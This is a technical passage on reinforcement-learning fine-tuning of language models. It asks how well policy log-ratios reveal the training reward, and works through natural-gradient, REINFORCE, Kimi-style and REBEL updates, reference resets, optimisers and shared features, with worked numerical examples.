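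log π_{k+1}(a|s) − log π_k(a|s) = η A_k(s,a) − log Z_k(s), where Z_k(s) = Σ_a π_k(a|s) exp(η A_k(s,a))

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Adding the updates over all tokens and all training steps gives

log π_T(y|x) − log π_0(y|x) = c r(y) − η Σ_k V_k(x) − Σ_k Σ_i log Z_k(s_i)

The first term is the one we want, and the second is the same for every response to the prompt. The third term is new, and it can differ between responses because each response passes through its own states, each with its own partition functions. When a response was a single action, all responses to a prompt shared one partition function per training step.

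Fortunately, it is small when the steps are small. The advantages in a state average to zero under the current policy, so expanding the exponential gives

log Z_k(s) ≈ (η²/2) × (variance of A_k(s,a) when a comes from π_k)

Each training step of size η adds an error of order η², and a run with total step c has c/η steps, so the total error is of order ηc. As η goes to zero with c fixed, the policy is again the exact exponential tilt of the reference by the reward.

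The best response in the two-token example earns 1. At c = 2, its log-ratio should differ by 0.8 from that of a response that starts with B and earns 0.6.

| Number of steps | Step size | Difference in log-ratio | Reward gap read from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.366 | 0.183 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.597 | 0.299 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.781 | 0.390 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 0.798 | 0.399 |

The whole shortfall comes from the state after A, where the next token determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. After B, the next token doesn't affect the reward, so the partition function there is always 1. In general, the error lowers the log-ratios of responses that pass through states where the reward still depends on the next token. The two responses that start with A pass through the same states, so their errors cancel in the difference between their log-ratios, which is exactly 2 in every row. An investigator can therefore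 get an exact reading at any step size by comparing responses that differ only in their last token.

The error arises because the token-level update averages the reward before exponentiating it. A mirror-descent step on whole responses multiplies a token's probability by the average of exp(ηr) over the ways the current policy might finish the response. The token-level update instead multiplies it by exp(η × the average of r), which agrees only to first order in η. The exact result for whole responses relied on expected reward being linear in their probabilities. Expected reward isn't linear in token probabilities, because the probability of a response is a product of them.

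### How large the error can be

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) prove a matching one-step expansion in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, a paper mainly about training with random rewards. A token's log-ratio is η times its centred advantage, minus η²/2 times the variance, with an error of at most Cη³. Their C grows with the inverse cube of the smallest token probability, because they estimate advantages from a few samples and divide by the token's probability. With exact advantages and rewards between 0 and 1, the same calculation gives C of about 0.016, so the η² term dominates the error for small steps.

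On average, the sum of the squared terms doesn't keep growing with the length of the response. V_k(s_i) is a forecast of the final reward, updated as the policy writes each token. Successive changes in an accurate forecast are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the reward. A reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, however many tokens the response has. The error added by one training step therefore averages at most about η²/8 over responses drawn from the current policy, which adds up to ηc/8 over the run.

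With η = 0.1 and c = 5, that is about 0.06. The log-ratios of two responses with rewards 1 and 0 should differ by 5, so the average error is around 1% of that difference.

This average covers what the policy wrote during training. The guarantee for a single response is much weaker: an error of at most ηc/8 per token, or about 62 for a response of 1,000 tokens. A response could get near that limit only if, at every position, its own token left the outcome open and almost every other token would have settled it. The policy would hardly ever produce such a response. But test responses that an auditor writes by hand aren't sampled from the policy, so the auditor can't assume that the average applies to them.

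### What a single token's log-ratio measures

For small steps, a token's log-ratio is its accumulated advantage, the sum over training of η A_k(s,a). The advantage A_k measures how much better the token was than the policy's average choice at stage k. Most tokens in ordinary training receive no reward, but a token can still have a large positive or negative log-ratio if it made a good ending more or less likely.

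The ranking of two tokens can reverse during training. In the example, with very small steps, the log-ratio of A minus that of B is log((1 + exp(c))/2) − 0.6c. This difference is −0.019 at c = 0.5 and +0.234 at c = 2, and it changes sign at about c = 0.82. An investigator reading the first token would therefore reach opposite conclusions from these two checkpoints of the same run. The log-ratio gaps between whole responses grow in proportion to c and never change sign.

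We can get a general formula by summing the tilted probabilities of all the responses that begin the same way. Write E_0 for an average over the ways the reference might finish. Then the token's log-ratio is

log E_0[exp(c r) | s, a] − log E_0[exp(c r) | s]

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves the corresponding identity for the summed log-ratio of a partial response, with β in place of 1/c. It also shows that the exponential average lies between the reference's average reward and the best reward the reference could reach, and moves from the average to the best as β falls. An early checkpoint therefore favours tokens that lead to a high average reward under the reference, while a late one favours tokens that could lead to a very high reward. In the example, A has the lower average, 0.5 against 0.6, but the higher maximum.

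Treating token log-ratios as rewards has another problem, which would remain even without the reversal. Suppose a developer assigns any number to each unfinished response and zero to each finished one, then adds the change in that number to the reward for each token. Over a full response, these additions sum to minus the number assigned to the prompt. That sum is the same for every response to the prompt, so exact training with small steps produces the same policy. We therefore can't tell from the log-ratios whether the developer rewarded only the final answer or also rewarded intermediate steps in this way.

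Researchers nevertheless use token log-ratios as *implicit process rewards*, scores for the individual steps of a solution. Ordinary process reward models need a label for each step, which is expensive. Yuan and colleagues instead train a model only on whether complete solutions are right. The model's prediction is β times the log-ratio of the whole response, and they read step scores from the log-ratios of its tokens. On competition maths problems, their models chose among 64 sampled solutions more accurately than a model trained on automatically generated step labels, with less than 1/38 as much training data. Adding step labels to the training brought no further gain.

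These results show that the scores are useful, but we can infer little about a real reward from the theory behind them. The identity for partial responses holds for any two language models, trained or not, because the probability ratio of a partial response equals the reference's average of the ratio over the complete responses that begin with it. The identity guarantees that the token scores are consistent with the log-ratio of the whole response, but not that this log-ratio matches a reward someone used. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the token-level version of the earlier point, that any fine-tuned model is optimal for some reward, to let a policy assign credit to its own tokens.

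Choosing a good solution is also easier than finding the mistake in a bad one. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) tests an implicit process reward model on ProcessBench, where models must locate the first error in a maths solution. The model averages 23.8 out of 100 when a step's score includes all the text before it, and 25.4 when it includes only the step's own tokens. Accumulated advantage may explain part of these low scores. A mistake gets a log-ratio near zero if it hardly lowers the expected reward, either because the policy usually goes on to correct it or because the solution already had no chance of success.

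*EP-GRPO* (2026) uses token log-ratios more cautiously. During training, it treats them as a readily available signal about individual tokens, but interprets each one according to whether the complete response did better or worse than average.

### Two versions of the natural gradient

So far we have used Kakade's natural gradient, which weights the Fisher information of the next-token distribution in each state by how often the policy reaches that state. Müller and colleagues study an alternative based on the *state-action distribution*, which gives how often the policy is in each state and takes each action there. The two gradients are identical for a single decision but differ for longer responses.

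In continuous time, both have the central path property, so the policy at time t is optimal for a penalty of strength 1/t. They differ in what the penalty charges for. Kakade's version, as Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove, maximises

R(π) − (1/t) Σ_s d(s) KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_0(·|s))

where R(π) is the expected reward and d(s) is how often π visits state s. This penalty needn't be convex in the policy, so the proof from the previous section doesn't apply directly. Müller and Cayci get around this by describing each policy through its state-action distribution. The expected reward is then linear and the penalty convex, and the old argument works.

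For a language model without discounting, the penalty adds up the KL divergence at every token of a response, and this sum exactly equals the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole responses. Kakade's path therefore consists of exponential tilts by the reward, which agrees with the token-by-token calculation for small steps.

The state-action version instead penalises the KL divergence between state-action distributions, so it also penalises the policy for reaching different states. With two-token responses, a change in the first token's probabilities is penalised twice, because it also changes how often the policy reaches each state at the second position. The first token's probabilities therefore change less. In the example at t = 2, the log-ratios of A and B differ by 0.117 instead of 0.234, and those of the best response and a B response differ by 0.683 instead of 0.8.

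The reward can still be recovered, but only with a weighted sum of the log-ratios. Counting the first token's log-ratio twice restores the gap of 0.8. For responses of n tokens, the first token's log-ratio would need a weight of n, the second's n − 1, and so on down to 1. The usual unweighted sum would give distorted rewards even from a perfect run of this method. Kakade's version is more relevant to language models because PPO descends from it. Müller and colleagues link the state-action version to relative entropy policy search, a less common method.

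### Tools, users and chance

When a language model works as an agent, part of the transcript comes from outside the model. The model may call a search engine, run a program or ask the user a question, and the reply becomes part of the next state. If the reply is random, a token's Q-value is an average over the states that might follow, but the transcript contains only the state that did follow, so the values along the transcript no longer cancel.

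Pan and Schölkopf split the total reward of such a transcript into the value of the starting state, the advantages of the agent's actions, which they call skill, and a remainder they call luck. The luck in one transition is the value of the state that followed minus the average value of the states that could have followed. Training changes the policy only through the advantages, so the log-ratio of the agent's tokens does not include luck.

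Suppose an agent chooses between two search tools, one of which finds the right document 80% of the time and the other 50%. The reward is 1 if the tool finds the right document and 0 otherwise, and the agent makes no further decisions. Exact training makes the log-ratios of the two choices differ by 0.3c, which correctly reflects the gap in average reward. But two transcripts that use the same tool have equal log-ratios, even if one received a reward of 1 and the other 0. The log-ratios are a sensible way to judge the agent's choices, but they don't show the reward for each result.

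When the agent has later decisions to make, the luck depends on the value of each state under every policy along the way, and the final policy alone doesn't determine these values. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, find the same obstacle at the KL-regularised optimum, where the reward for an action equals β times its log-ratio plus a difference of values that the two policies don't determine. They prove that, however random the environment is, the log-ratio equals the action's optimal advantage divided by β, where the advantage includes future KL penalties.

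Their result assumes a policy at the optimum, but we can extend it to runs that stop early. Müller and Cayci's theorem shows that a continuous natural-gradient run stopped at time t is optimal for a penalty of strength 1/t, even when transitions are random. Its log-ratios are therefore t times the optimal advantages for that penalty. Random transitions invalidate only the last step, which recovers rewards from advantages.

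Evidence from trained agents is mixed. Oh and colleagues score agents' actions by the log-ratio between publicly available trained models and their reference models, across five benchmarks and four model families. These scores outperformed both measures of the model's confidence and dedicated reward models. However, developers rarely release the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning, so the log-ratios may also reflect other training. Oh and colleagues also chose the best way to combine token scores separately for each task.

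Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, got weaker results from a log-ratio model trained on the outcomes of agent tasks. Using it to pick the best of five attempts gave an overall score of 54.7 across nine tasks, compared with 52.7 for a single attempt without sampling. A reward model trained on state values from a tree search reached 61.5. On a set of simulated science experiments, the log-ratio model lowered the score from 48.5 to 35.4. The two reward models also had different training targets, so the gap between them can't be attributed to randomness alone.

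An auditor can still recover reward gaps from some parts of an agent's transcript. The text after the last random reply is an ordinary language-model response whose prompt is the whole transcript up to that point. Exact training gives this prompt the same total step as any other, so the auditor could hold this prompt fixed, write two different final answers and compare their log-ratios. For small steps, the log-ratios differ by c times the difference in reward, because both answers follow the same random replies.

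## Do the algorithms used on language models take the exact step?

Most do not take the exact step. PPO and GRPO, the two best-known algorithms for training language models on rewards, build on REINFORCE, which follows the ordinary policy gradient. REINFORCE moves each response in proportion to both its probability and its advantage, so the log-ratio of a rare response carries little information about its reward. Other methods fit log-ratios directly to rewards. Some target the exact tilt but reach it only if they take enough gradient steps before drawing new responses.

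As before, the policy is tabular, a whole response counts as one action, and the gradients are exact unless stated otherwise. Any departure from the exact tilt therefore comes from the update rule.

### REINFORCE weights each response by its probability

REINFORCE draws responses from the current policy and raises the log-probability of each one in proportion to its reward. A rare response seldom appears among the samples, so it seldom gets a push. On average, its parameter moves by the ordinary gradient derived earlier, times a learning rate α:

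θ_y ← θ_y + α π(y) (r(y) − J)

where J is again the average reward. The table shows the first step on the earlier example with three responses, for a small learning rate and per unit of α:

| Response | Reward | π_0 | Change in parameter | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.01 | +0.004 | −0.070 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.70 | +0.182 | +0.108 |
| C | 0 | 0.29 | −0.186 | −0.259 |

Normalisation subtracts 0.074 from every response's log-probability. This is more than A gained, so A's probability falls even though its reward is the highest. An investigator who read these log-ratios as rewards would conclude that training had penalised A and would rank it below B, whereas the exact step ranks A first.

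A's position in the last column depends very little on its reward. Suppose the investigator knows that B earned 0.9 and C earned 0, and uses those rewards to set the scale. A's log-ratio then implies a reward of 0.46, although its true reward is 1. If its true reward had been 0, the same calculation would have given 0.43. A is so rare that its parameter hardly moves either way. B's parameter goes up and C's goes down by about the same amount, which leaves A roughly halfway between them.

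We can undo the weighting after a single small step. The parameter changes sum to zero over all responses, so the unweighted average of the log-ratios is minus the constant that normalisation subtracted. Subtracting that average from each log-ratio and dividing by π_0(y) gives α times the advantage. For A this is 0.0036/0.01 = 0.36, the correct value. But a language model has far too many responses to average over, and dividing by a tiny probability magnifies any error in the log-ratio. The correction also fails once the probabilities have changed much, because later steps used different weights.

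The weighting is more severe when the policy writes one token at a time. *Fast Convergence of Softmax Policy Mirror Ascent* (Asad, Babanezhad and colleagues, 2024) gives a gradient formula for problems with several decisions. In it, the gradient for a token is multiplied by the token's own probability and also by the probability of reaching the text before it. Together these give the probability that a response begins with exactly that text and token. If each of the first 20 tokens had a probability of one half, the product would be about one in a million. REINFORCE on a tabular policy would therefore barely change the probabilities of late tokens in any particular long response. In a language model these probabilities do change, because updates from other texts alter the parameters they share.

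A KL penalty toward the reference corrects the weighting eventually. In proving their theorem about REINFORCE, Huang and colleagues derive how fast this happens. Let e_t(y) be the gap between a response's parameter and the value it needs at the KL-regularised optimum. One step of REINFORCE gives

e_{t+1}(y) = e_t(y) + αβ π_t(y) [ē_t − e_t(y)]

where ē_t is the average error over responses from the current policy. An error that is the same for all responses has no effect on the policy, so training has finished when every response has the average error. Each step moves a response a fraction αβπ_t(y) of the way there. If αβ is 0.01, a response with a probability of one in a thousand needs about 69,000 steps to get halfway. With the explicit natural-gradient update and ηβ = 0.01, every response would get halfway in 69 steps, however rare it was. A penalised run of REINFORCE can therefore have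 the right log-ratios for its common responses long before it has them for its rare ones.

A method can avoid the weighting problem without taking the natural-gradient step. Asad and colleagues study an update that multiplies each probability by 1 + ηA(y), where A(y) is the advantage, instead of by an exponential. The logarithm of 1 + ηA(y) is close to ηA(y) when η is small, so a run with many small steps follows the exact path. With one large step of η = 1 in the example, the ranking is right but the gaps are somewhat off. The log-ratio gaps are 0.076 between A and B and 1.25 between B and C, where exact training gives 0.1 and 0.9. In their tests on video games and simulated robots, the method did about as well as PPO or better.

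### When the best response almost disappears

In the three-response example, A was rare from the start. But REINFORCE can make even a common best response rare, as in the theorem of Huang and colleagues discussed earlier. They call this *coverage collapse*. A policy's *coverage* is the average number of samples it needs to produce a best response, so higher coverage is worse.

Their problem has one prompt and depends on a target accuracy ε of at most 1/64. The best response has reward 1 and starting probability 1/6. A second response has reward 1 − 3ε and starting probability 1/3. At least 1/ε wrong responses, each with reward 0, share the remaining half of the probability equally.

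At the first step, the two good responses have nearly the same advantage, about 1/2. The second-best is twice as likely as the best, so its parameter rises twice as fast. Each wrong response is rare, so its parameter hardly moves. The wrong responses lose probability mainly because the second-best response's parameter keeps growing, which also takes probability from the best response. The average reward rises throughout because the policy is replacing wrong responses with an almost perfect one.

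Huang and colleagues prove that a run cannot get within ε of the best possible reward, and stay there, without first passing through a policy that gives the best response with a probability below

7 exp(−1/(4√ε))

The run also needs at least exp(1/(4√ε)) / (630 α√ε) steps. These bounds hold for any fixed learning rate up to 1/5, with or without a KL penalty. The problem has no noise and no interference between responses, so neither can be the cause.

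For ε = 0.01, the upper bound on the best response's probability is 57%, which rules out nothing because that probability starts at 17%. For ε = 0.001, the probability must fall below 0.26%, and the run takes at least 680 steps at the largest allowed learning rate. For ε = 0.0001, the probability falls below one in ten billion, and the run takes at least 57 billion steps. Without a KL penalty, the minimum for ε = 0.001 rises to about 4 × 10²⁵ steps. Sampling from the starting policy instead would take six tries on average to produce the best response.

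The proof also lets us calculate what an investigator would read at the bottom of the collapse. If ε = 0.0001, the good responses have rewards of 1 and 0.9997. The log-ratio of the second-best response is then at least 25 higher than that of a wrong one, while the log-ratio of the best response is at most about 2.5 higher. If the investigator scaled the readings so that the second-best response had a reward of 1, the best response would seem to have a reward of 0.1 or less, and the investigator would mistake it for a wrong answer slightly better than the others.

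A KL penalty strong enough to prevent this, by pulling each response back toward its starting probability, also stops the policy from reaching the target. Huang and colleagues show that a run can stay within ε of the best reward only if β is at most about 2.2ε. With β that small, the penalty has little effect until the second-best response is far ahead of the best one.

### Prompts that barely move

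Exact training gives every prompt the same total step, but under REINFORCE the step varies between prompts. Suppose a prompt has one right answer with a reward of 1 and a probability of p, and one wrong answer with a reward of 0. A small step of REINFORCE widens the log-ratio gap between them by 2αp(1 − p), where p(1 − p) is the variance of the reward under the policy. The gap grows by 0.5α on a prompt that the model gets right 50% of the time, but by only 0.002α on one that it gets right 0.1% or 99.9% of the time. An investigator who compared the gaps would think that the reward was 250 times as strong on the first prompt.

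*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for any neural network policy that generates one token at a time and is trained with exact gradients and very small steps, with or without a KL penalty. The training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance of the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. If V is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times larger. The bound also depends on the length of the responses and the sensitivity of the network to its parameters, so it does not predict how long a particular run will take.

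The variance can be low because the rewards are similar or because the policy almost always gives the same answer, and only the second case distorts the reading. If a reward model gives a prompt's likely responses scores of 0.50 and 0.51, their log-ratios will differ little under exact training too, and the investigator will correctly infer a small reward gap. In the second case, with scores of 0 and 1, exact training still produces a large gap between the log-ratios, whereas REINFORCE produces a small one. An investigator would need the starting probabilities as well as the log-ratios to tell a small reward gap from a prompt that was too easy or too hard.

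Razin and colleagues also show that the same reward model can have a high variance for one language model and a low variance for another, so two language models trained on identical rewards may have quite different log-ratios. For any starting policy, a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly can raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can raise it fast. The proofs assume tabular policies, but the general pattern also held in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. In some of these experiments, training on a proxy reward with a higher variance worked better than training on the true reward.

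### Fitting log-ratios to rewards

Some developers replace the policy gradient with a regression. Write ℓ(y) for the log-ratio of a new policy to the current one, π_t. The exact mirror-descent step satisfies

ℓ(y) = η r(y) − log Z_t

for every response. A developer can therefore draw responses from π_t, calculate the right-hand side for each and adjust the model to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. Rare responses contribute less to the average loss, but the loss is zero only at the exact tilt, so the weighting does not change the location of the minimum.

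The difficulty is computing Z_t, an average of exp(ηr) over all responses. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* that estimates of Z_t from a few samples can be very unstable. They write the step size η as 1/τ and call τ the regularisation parameter. Suppose τ = 0.02, so η = 50, and the model answers a prompt correctly 5% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The true value of log Z_t is about 47. If the developer estimates it from eight answers, there is a 66% chance that all eight are wrong and the estimate of log Z_t is 0.

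Moonshot AI avoided this problem in training its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models by using the mean reward r̄ in place of the log-partition term. Their loss is the average over responses from π_t of

[ℓ(y) − (r(y) − r̄)/τ]²

The mean reward is much easier to estimate. In the case with eight wrong answers, the estimate is 0 and the true mean is 0.05, so the error shifts the target by 2.5 instead of 47.

However, no policy can match these targets. If every response had a log-ratio of (r(y) − r̄)/τ, the probabilities would sum to more than one. Had the regression reduced all the log-ratios by the same amount, the result would still have been the exact tilt. But the loss is lowest when it reduces them unevenly. A Lagrange multiplier for the constraint on the sum gives the condition

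ℓ(y) + μ π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y) = (r(y) − r̄)/τ

where μ is a positive constant for the prompt. Xu and colleagues solve this for ℓ(y) with the Lambert W function, which returns the number w for which w·exp(w) equals its input:

ℓ(y) = (r(y) − r̄)/τ − W(μ exp((r(y) − r̄)/τ))

W is increasing, so responses with higher rewards lose more. The responses stay in the correct order, but the gaps between them shrink.

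For a reward of 1 or 0 and a small τ, Xu and colleagues' formulas imply that one fully solved step separates right from wrong answers by about p/τ + log(1/p), where p is the current success rate. The exact step separates them by 1/τ at every success rate. With τ = 0.02:

| Success rate p | Log-ratio gap, Kimi-style step | Log-ratio gap, exact step | Reward gap inferred from the Kimi-style step |
|---|---|---|---|
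| 0.9 | 45.1 | 50 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 25.7 | 50 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 11.6 | 50 | 0.23 |
| 0.05 | 5.6 | 50 | 0.11 |

The last column multiplies the Kimi-style gap by τ, which is how an investigator who assumed an exact step would infer the reward gap. The true reward gap is 1 in every row, but the inferred gap is close to the model's success rate. Someone comparing prompts would wrongly conclude that the reward gap was largest on the problems the model could already solve.

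The distortion is much smaller for small steps. With τ = 1, the gaps in the three-response example are 0.092 and 0.855 instead of 0.1 and 0.9. For smaller steps, the relative error is about half the reward variance divided by τ², so halving the step size cuts the error to about a quarter. However, Xu and colleagues describe small values of τ, which mean large steps, as typical in practice.

The investigator can correct for the distortion if they have the policies from just before and just after a fully solved step. The condition above shows that the reward equals τ times the log-ratio, plus a multiple of the probability ratio, plus a constant for the prompt. Xu and colleagues prove that the Kimi-style step maximises the expected reward minus two penalties, the usual KL penalty and one on the *χ² divergence*, which is the average squared relative change in probability. The log-ratio comes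 from the KL penalty and the extra term comes from the χ² penalty. After many steps, the investigator would need the probability ratio from each one, and they cannot work these out from the final policy and the reference alone.

The χ² penalty makes the updates more conservative when the model solves few problems, and Xu and colleagues credit it for the method's stability. In their experiments on maths problems, the Kimi-style loss did better than GRPO. A developer who cares only about performance may therefore prefer a method that makes the reward harder to read from the policy.

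REBEL, which Zhaolin Gao and others introduced in 2024, removes the log-partition term without approximating it. It draws two responses y and y′ to the same prompt and reduces the average of

[(ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′))/η − (r(y) − r(y′))]²

The unknown constant cancels, as it does when an investigator compares two log-ratios. Huang and colleagues show that if both responses come from the current policy, the exact tilt is the only policy that minimises this loss.

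### A correct target is not enough

These losses have to be minimised by gradient descent, which brings the probability weighting back. At the start of each round the new policy equals the current one, so every ℓ(y) is zero. The gradients of the REBEL and Kimi losses are then multiples of the REINFORCE gradient. A developer who took only one gradient step per batch of responses would be running REINFORCE with a different learning rate.

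Later steps on the same round move the policy toward the target, but slowly for rare responses. The three-response example shows this with η = 1, exact gradients and the learning rate that Huang and colleagues use in their proof for REBEL. After four gradient steps, the log-ratio gap between B and C is 0.79, most of the way to its target of 0.9, but the gap between A and B is −0.37 and its target is 0.1. A's log-ratio does not overtake B's until about the 115th step. If A's starting probability were one in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred, this would take roughly a hundred times as long.

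Huang and colleagues report that developers commonly take one to four gradient steps per round. In a tabular policy, so few steps would leave the probabilities of rare responses close to those REINFORCE gives, whichever loss the developer chose.

With a first-order approximation to the log-partition term, this becomes the regression that the natural gradient solves in one step. Gradient descent approaches the solution gradually, and most slowly in the directions where the Fisher information is small, which change only rare responses.

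### Resetting the reference

Developers who keep an ordinary KL penalty but reset its reference to the latest policy would follow the exact path if every stage converged. If the penalty has strength 1/η, each fully converged stage adds η to the total step.

With a fixed reference, the penalty must be weak enough for the policy to reach the target from the original model in one stage, which leaves room for coverage collapse. With resets, each stage only has to make a small improvement, so the penalty can be strong. If the second-best response gets ahead of the best one within a stage, a strong penalty quickly pulls it back.

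Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference on a milder version of their problem. This version has 102 responses. The best has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/16, the second-best has a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 1/3, and the rest have rewards of 0. They used a penalty of about 0.04 for the fixed reference, the strongest that would still allow an average reward comfortably above 0.99, and a penalty of 1.28 for the resets. All the runs followed exact gradients with a learning rate of 1.

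| Reference | Gradient steps until the average reward first reached 0.99 |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 7,364 |
| Reset every 100 steps | 2,911 |
| Reset every 10 steps | 520 |

The schedule that learned fastest would not give the best reading. By the error formula for penalised REINFORCE, each step of the first stage moves the best response about 8% of the remaining way to its target, so it gets a little over halfway in ten steps and almost all the way in a hundred. Each wrong response moves more slowly because its probability is only 0.6%. It gets less than a tenth of the way in ten steps and, at best, a little over halfway in a hundred. Frequent resets therefore raised the average reward quickly, but each stage stopped well short of the exact tilt. With a reset after every gradient step, the run is REINFORCE without a penalty, because the penalty's gradient is zero when the policy equals the reference.

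How close must each stage come? Let e_t(y) now be the difference between the log-probability that stage t actually produced and the one that the exact step from the same starting point would have produced. Over T stages,

log π_T(y) − log π_0(y) = ηT r(y) + e_0(y) + e_1(y) + … + e_{T−1}(y) + constant

Huang and colleagues prove that resets work if the KL divergence of each new policy from its exact target is at most

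1 / (64 C T² log(eT))

where C is the coverage of the original model and e is the base of natural logarithms. The average reward then falls short of the best possible by at most log(2C)/(ηT), close to the guarantee for exact mirror descent. On most prompts, every policy along the way also gives a best response at least half as often as the original model did.

With C = 6 and ten stages, the tolerance is about 0.000008. This is strict for common responses but not for rare ones. A response that should have a probability of one in a million could lose almost all of it during a stage, since removing the response adds only about 0.000001 to the KL divergence. The theorem can guarantee a good average reward and a reasonable chance of some best response without controlling the log-ratio of each response.

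For the regression methods, Huang and colleagues use a different measure of error, closer to what an investigator needs. They subtract the average log-ratio from each ℓ(y), divide by η and compare the result with the response's advantage. The average squared difference, over responses from π_t, is the *centred squared error*. It measures the error in rewards read from one stage, apart from the constant that no one can recover. The REBEL loss is exactly twice this error when both responses come from π_t. The Kimi loss, divided by η², equals this error plus the average of [KL(π_t‖π)]²/η². The second term favours policies close to the current one, which is another way to see why the Kimi-style step is too small.

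The tolerance for the centred squared error depends on the largest error for any single response. With C = 6, ten stages, η = 1 and no error larger than 1, the tolerance is about 0.00011. The typical error in the rewards read from a stage would then be about 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing the final log-ratio by the total step averages the errors of the stages, so a common response would still have an error of around 0.01 at the end. A response with a probability of one in ten thousand could be wrong by 1 at every stage without exceeding the tolerance, and its final reading could then be wrong by the full range of the reward.

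Huang and colleagues also prove that suitable versions of penalised policy gradient, the Kimi method and REBEL can meet such tolerances from samples. For a target accuracy ε, penalised policy gradient and REBEL need on the order of 1/ε³ gradient steps. The Kimi method needs on the order of 1/ε^3.5, because it must take smaller steps to limit the bias from the mean reward. The proofs allow responses to share parameters, but only as weights on fixed features, and they assume that the reward is a linear function of the same features.

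Training runs vary in how often they reset the reference. According to Huang and colleagues, Kimi K1.5 and K2 compare each new policy with the current one, so they reset at every round. DeepSeek-R1's training reset the reference periodically, and DeepSeekMath's reset it when the reward model was retrained. Other regression methods, such as A\*-PO, keep the original reference throughout. An investigator who knows the schedule can judge whether a strong penalty was possible, but still needs to know how many gradient steps each stage took.

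### Adam and Muon

Most developers pass the gradient through an optimiser such as Adam, which divides each parameter's average recent gradient by that gradient's typical size. Like the natural gradient, Adam enlarges small gradients, but it does not use the Fisher matrix. On the first step with exact gradients, it moves every parameter by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. In the three-response example, A and B both go up by α and C goes down by α, so the log-ratios of A and B are equal and exceed C's by 2α. This step removes the size of the advantage along with the weighting by probability, so an investigator would learn only which responses were better than average.

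Muon, which Moonshot AI used to train Kimi K2, works on whole weight matrices. It makes the singular values of each update, which measure how strongly the update acts in different directions, roughly equal. This too evens out large and small gradients without using the policy's probabilities, so neither optimiser turns an ordinary policy gradient into the exact step.

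## What happens when responses and prompts share parameters?

Shared parameters make the reward read from the policy approximate. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt and response, so a training step can't set each log-probability separately. The natural gradient fits the rewards as closely as the weights allow, with the best fit on the responses the policy gives most often. With ordinary gradients, each response's reward also affects the log-probabilities of other responses with similar gradients. Under either method, a response that never came up in training still gets a log-ratio, but it depends on the rewards of other responses and hardly at all on the response's own reward.

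### The natural gradient as a regression

A *log-linear policy* describes each response to a prompt by a list of numbers, its *features* φ(x,y), and has one trainable weight for each feature:

π_θ(y|x) ∝ exp(θ·φ(x,y))

In this form, responses with the same features always have the same probability. To allow any reference policy, we can write π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) exp(θ·φ(x,y)) and start training from θ = 0. A tabular policy is the special case with a separate feature for every response to every prompt. Huang and colleagues use log-linear policies as a simple model of fine-tuning with the pretrained features frozen.

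The gradient of log π(y|x) with respect to θ is the *score* of the response:

g(x,y) = φ(x,y) − (average of φ(x,·) under the policy)

Now suppose we try to predict every advantage as a weighted sum of the entries of the score. The best weights w minimise

E[(A(x,y) − w·g(x,y))²]

where the average is over training prompts and over responses from the current policy. Setting the derivative to zero gives

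E[g gᵀ] w = E[g A]

The matrix on the left is the Fisher information matrix F, and the vector on the right is the ordinary gradient of the expected reward, so the solution is the natural gradient. This regression is called *compatible function approximation*, and for a tabular policy it fits the advantages exactly.

Each natural-gradient step adds ηw to θ. If w_t is the solution at step t, then after T steps

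log π_T(y|x) − log π_0(y|x) = η (w_0 + w_1 + … + w_{T−1})·φ(x,y) + constant

The constant depends only on the prompt. Scores average to zero for each prompt, so fitting the advantage gives the same coefficients as fitting the reward. The log-ratio is therefore a sum of T fits to the reward, each weighting responses by their probability under the policy at that step.

If the reward is a linear function of the features plus a constant for each prompt, every fit is exact, so the weighting makes no difference and all the w_t have the same effect on the policy. The log-ratio is therefore c times the reward, up to a constant for each prompt.

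Müller and colleagues prove that a model with far fewer parameters than a tabular policy can follow the exact tilt. Suppose a policy makes ten independent choices with 100 options each. A tabular policy would need 100¹⁰ parameters, one for each combination, but ten separate tables need only 1,000. If the reward is a sum of ten terms, one for each choice, the ten-table model follows the exact tilt in continuous time.

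### What the features leave out

If the reward isn't linear in the features, the log-ratio loses whatever the features can't express. Suppose a prompt has three responses and the policy has a single feature:

| Response | Feature | π_0 | Reward | Reading, relative to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

A and B have identical features, so every step multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and the policy always samples A three times as often as B. The best single prediction for the pair is their average reward under that sampling, 0.75. After a total step of c, their log-ratios both exceed C's by 0.75c. If the reference had sampled B three times as often as A, the gap would have been 0.25c.

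Rewards of 0.75 for both A and B would have produced the same policy at every step. The investigator therefore can't recover the difference by training longer or measuring the probabilities more precisely. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) states the general rule that the policy gradient depends only on the part of the advantage that the scores can express, and credits this rule to Konda and Tsitsiklis.

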